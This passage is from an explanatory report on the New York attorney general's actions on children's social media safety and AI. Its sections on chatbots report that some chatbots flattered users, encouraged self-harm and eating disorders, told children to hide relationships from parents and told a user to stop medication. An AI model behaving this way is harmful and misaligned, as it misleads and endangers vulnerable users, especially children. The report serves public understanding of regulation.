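- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts
- checks to detect users under 18, and an independent auditor who can report concerns to the attorneys general

If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block expands to nine hours.

*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the payment equals about three months of its profits. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the safety terms but told Jackson she would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more of the evidence. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called the optional feed a "major missed opportunity" because few people change default settings. Both criticisms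 are reasonable, but a trial could have ended in defeat or years of appeals, while the settlement puts limits on the apps within months.

### How states work together

A multistate coalition, a group of attorneys general who investigate, sue or write to companies together, brought the Meta case. Usually a few offices lead. Their lawyers issue subpoenas, review documents, hire experts and negotiate, while the other states contribute staff or money. Each attorney general still represents only their own state and can stay out of a deal. The arrangement lets small states take on companies they could not afford to fight alone, and it lets a company settle dozens of claims at once.

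In October 2024 James and California's attorney general led 14 attorneys general in suing TikTok, each separately under their own state's law. Separate cases cost more, but a bad ruling in one does not defeat the others. James alleged that TikTok used addictive features to keep children watching and misrepresented how well its safety tools worked.

James deserves only part of the credit for a joint result. She helped start the Meta investigation, but only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the case to trial. Fortune (2026) called the Meta deal the largest the New York attorney general's office had ever reached with a single company, ahead of "the state's $7.4 billion settlement" with Purdue and the Sacklers. Both figures are national totals. New York's share of the Purdue deal, announced in 2025, is at most $250 million. A state's own share is a better measure than the national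 total, though it doesn't show how much the state's lawyers contributed.

### Social media rules for children

James also championed two state laws on children's data and social media, which Hochul signed in June 2024. The Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, bars websites and apps from collecting or using the personal data of people under 18 unless they have informed consent or need the data to provide the service. For children under 13, it follows the federal privacy rules. The SAFE for Kids Act restricts "addictive feeds," which pick posts for users based on their data or past behavior. James's office can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per violation of either law.

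The Legislature left much of the detail of the SAFE for Kids Act to James. Her office proposed rules in September 2025 and released the final version on July 28, 2026. The rules take effect on January 25, 2027, and require covered platforms to establish that a user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before showing an addictive feed. Platforms also need a parent's consent to send a minor notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Children can still search for posts and see those from accounts they follow.

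A platform is covered if its users spend at least 20 percent of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. It must offer at least one way to prove age without a government ID and have each method tested for accuracy every year.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued James on November 23, 2026, to block the rules. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026), the group mainly argues that the state is interfering with free expression because choosing and arranging posts is speech. The state answers that it is regulating how feeds and notifications keep children on a platform, not what anyone may post or read.

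The courts have not settled the point. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said a platform's choices about what to show can be protected speech, but it did not decide whether that covers a feed that only responds to a user's behavior, which is much of what New York restricts. NetChoice notes that it has won injunctions against similar laws in California and Arkansas. But in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law on addictive feeds, the closest match to New York's. New York's limits on feeds therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving.

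The age checks are harder to defend, because they affect adults too. NetChoice warned in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that every user would have to hand over sensitive information that hackers could steal. The rules partly address this by restricting what companies may do with the data, and some checks need very little of it. The age-verification company Verifymy, for example, says it can estimate age from where someone has used an email address, such as with a mortgage lender (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). Nadia Swanson of the Ali Forney Center, which helps homeless LGBTQ youth, told Net Influencer that having several options helps protect the anonymity of LGBTQ and immigrant users.

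The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2025) supported the aim of the rules but warned James's office that some methods of checking age have high error rates. These errors can lock adults out of a feed or let children in. Annual testing should catch the worst methods, though NetChoice objects that the cost will fall hardest on small platforms.

EPIC (2025), a privacy group, proposed the simpler approach of turning off addictive feeds and nighttime notifications for everyone and checking age only when someone asks to turn them on. Adults who did not want a personalized feed would never have to prove their age. The proposal would not satisfy NetChoice, since adults who did want one would still face a check, but platforms would collect less data.

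NetChoice filed a separate suit on November 13 against a state law that requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, argued that the state was forcing websites to act as its "mouthpieces." The Meta settlement avoids most of these constitutional disputes because Meta agreed to its terms, but it binds only Meta. If the SAFE for Kids rules survive, they will apply to Meta's competitors too.

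## What has she said and done about artificial intelligence?

On December 9, 2025, James and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies that make or distribute AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" were endangering people and demanded stronger protection for children. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the effort, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

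### The letter to chatbot makers

A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. It may flatter people, confirm their suspicions or encourage a rash decision. The Attorneys General (2025) traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People often give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree even when they are wrong.

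The letter defined a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user," including humanlike claims. Read literally, this covers every factual mistake, which no developer can promise to prevent. The letter's examples were narrower, with one chatbot insisting it was real and blushing and another reassuring a user that crazy people never wonder whether they are crazy.

The attorneys general linked chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. They also cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut, poisonings, domestic violence and hospital stays for psychosis. They said chatbots had encouraged eating disorders and told children to hide their romantic relationships with the chatbots from their parents. One chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed medication.

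Many of the examples involving children came from the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, whose adult researchers tested Character.AI using accounts registered to children. These tests show what a chatbot will tell a child, but not how often real children get such messages. Most of the other evidence came from news reports and lawsuits, and it is hard to know how much a chatbot contributed to any one death. Many of the attorneys general said their offices had received similar complaints.

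The letter contained 16 demands. The attorneys general wanted companies to test models for these outputs before release, recall products they could not fix, and permanently display a warning on the chat screen. They asked for outside audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also wanted independent researchers to be able to test models before release and publish their findings without company approval. Other demands concerned management, such as separating safety decisions from revenue decisions.

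The attorneys general said the companies might already be breaking laws that require them to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. They added that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states, and that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal.

The letter cited statutes from states such as Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Kentucky, but none from New York. The New York law that James could most readily use is probably General Business Law 349, since a chatbot that poses as a licensed therapist could mislead a reasonable consumer. The letter asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, but declining would not in itself have broken the law.

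### The OpenAI investigation

James went further with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. New York subpoenaed the company on June 12, 2026, as part of a multistate investigation, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). A subpoena does not accuse a company of breaking the law. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the subpoena sought documents on advertising, health data, and how the company keeps users engaged and treats minors and older people. The subpoena also covered "model sycophancy," the main subject of the December letter. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

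Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026), they alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Some of the states also want courts to limit work on self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that such models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

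New York was not among the eight, and it appears not to have sued as of early December 2026. The multistate investigation could still end in a suit, a settlement or no action.

### Private chats for sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its product, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists and doctors. Chapter 11 of the federal bankruptcy code lets a company sell its assets, with a judge's approval, to pay creditors, and this company's assets included users' private conversations.

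James was one of 40 attorneys general who intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy on October 14, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wanted any buyer to check ages effectively, block harmful content and get valid consent before using private chats to train AI. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before the sale. James's office warned that a new owner could drop the limits Character.AI had voluntarily placed on minors' chats, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

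Users had told the characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the chats would come with users' profiles and internet addresses, which could help a buyer identify them, and with risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Users who confided in a chatbot under that policy did not agree to share their conversations with a future buyer of the company. The states said that under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the old policy or honor requests to delete data.

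Bankruptcy law partly addresses this problem. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, a judge can approve a sale that departs from the policy only after an independent privacy ombudsman joins the case and the judge holds a hearing. The judge must also find that nobody has shown the sale would violate other laws. State attorneys general enforce many of those laws, which gives their objections some weight.

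The states' early results were mixed. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on October 30 that he would overrule their objections to the auction rules. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. But the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

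New York and the other states objected again on November 20, asking Shannon to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with any AI models trained on it. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) explained that deleting a child's chats does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from them, and that someone can sometimes recover personal information from the model. The states cited earlier federal cases, including a 2022 order that made the diet company WW International destroy any models it had built with data from children under 13.

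The company announced the winning bids on December 2. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the platform and its AI models, and Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company also disputed reports that it was selling to a data buyer, saying the new owner would run the service and existing users would keep their chat histories.

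Leaving out the minors' accounts meets one of the states' main objections. But about 19 million of the more than 21 million US accounts belong to users registered as adults, and some of those users may be children who gave a false age. The models may also have been trained on minors' chats. Transferring only the accounts of people who agree would let those who want to stay keep their histories, though it would probably lower the price. Shannon was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

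### How the RAISE Act works

Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In September 2026, James joined Hochul and the law's sponsors at a press conference about its next steps.

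Large developers must first register with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which opened its registration portal on November 10. They also pay fees that fund the state's oversight. They must then publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing their models' risks. The department can issue rules on safety and reporting, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so companies may not be completely free to set their own standards.

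A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) notes that this duty covers smaller frontier developers too.

James can sue a large developer that fails to file a required report, or that makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its own plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can impose its own penalties for certain disclosure and payment violations.

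Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer's engineers learn enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company must report it by 9 a.m. on Thursday, but it waits for an internal review to finish and reports the following Monday, four days late. James could sue for up to $1 million. If the company did this again, she could seek up to $3 million.

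For a company that only just passes the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a first violation and 0.6 percent for a later one. A developer with a hundred times as much revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for a first violation, in about ten minutes. Fines this small are unlikely to deter the largest developers, which probably have more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit.

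The reporting rule also depends on companies to disclose their own failures. In September 2026 James's office asked AI workers to report unsafe practices through its whistleblower process, which could reveal incidents that companies have not disclosed. New York labor law already protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial danger to public safety. Workers may still hesitate if their work is confidential or they fear for their careers.

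### A unit for AI enforcement

On November 17, 2026, two weeks after her re-election, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, give technical help to other investigators in the office and propose new policies. Its areas of work include privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety.

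ASSET is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. Cristy Phillips, previously the division's special counsel, leads the unit. The office was still hiring in mid-November, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. Few people have the technical skill to judge a developer's claims about its models, so the unit's value will depend heavily on whom Phillips can recruit.

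Besides the RAISE Act, the office can use several newer laws on chatbots and AI-generated content:

- a law under which companies that offer AI companions must make reasonable efforts to notice when a user may be suicidal and respond, and must regularly remind users that they are talking to AI
- a law against unsafe chatbot features for children, due to take effect in June 2027
- laws against the harmful distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones
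- the Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act, which requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI in place of human performers

General Business Law 349 and the SHIELD Act, the state's data security law, also apply to AI companies.

James's recorded statements about AI concern fraud, privacy, security and harm to users. In April 2024 she held a symposium on generative AI, and that September her office published a report on its benefits and risks (Legal Newsline, *New York AG issues report on generative AI's benefits and risks*, 2024). Her office has also warned about investment scams that use AI-generated celebrities. When she announced ASSET, she said that AI "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy" (Fox-Sowell, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

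In making the case for the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* went further, citing an international expert report that warned of biological attacks and of "society losing control over general-purpose AI." Whatever James herself emphasizes, her office will have to deal with such risks because she can sue over false statements about them.

### Should Washington set the rules?

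James joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have limited states' power to set their own AI safeguards, Fox-Sowell reported.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, although some accounts describe this one as a ban on enforcing those laws. The task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or that it "unconstitutionally regulate[s] interstate commerce," as quoted by CIO Dive. Congress could preempt state laws directly, but one proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in mid-November 2026.

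Technology companies complain that the patchwork of state laws is burdensome. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so it could have to file different reports about one incident in several states. The strictest state could set the rules for people who have no vote there. A federal agency might also hire technical experts more easily than a new state unit could.

The states mainly answer that Congress has not replaced their laws with its own. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said Congress "hasn't put basic protections in place," according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. The states are right on this point, because blocking their laws before Congress acts would leave users with less protection. The complaint about cost is also weak against the RAISE Act, since most of the act's duties fall on companies that can easily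 afford lawyers.

State enforcement also raises civil-liberties problems, which a single national rule would not necessarily solve. The December letter asked companies to publish a protocol on whether and when they would report conversations about drugs, violence or self-harm to police, parents or mental health professionals. Reporting these conversations would require companies to monitor private chats, and people in trouble might stop confiding in a chatbot or anyone else. That is hard to reconcile with the privacy that James and her colleagues defended in the Character.AI case. Their demand that chatbots adapt to a user's age could also lead to age checks like those already in dispute under the SAFE for Kids Act.

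Companies may also argue that pressure to suppress "false" answers violates the First Amendment. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over the 14-year-old's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The parties settled in October 2026, so the case will not produce an appeals court ruling on the question.

Congress could set one national standard and still let the states enforce it. It already does this with children's online privacy, where state attorneys general can sue under a federal law, as they did against Meta. That would address the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but James could no longer enforce any stricter New York rules that Congress chose to override.
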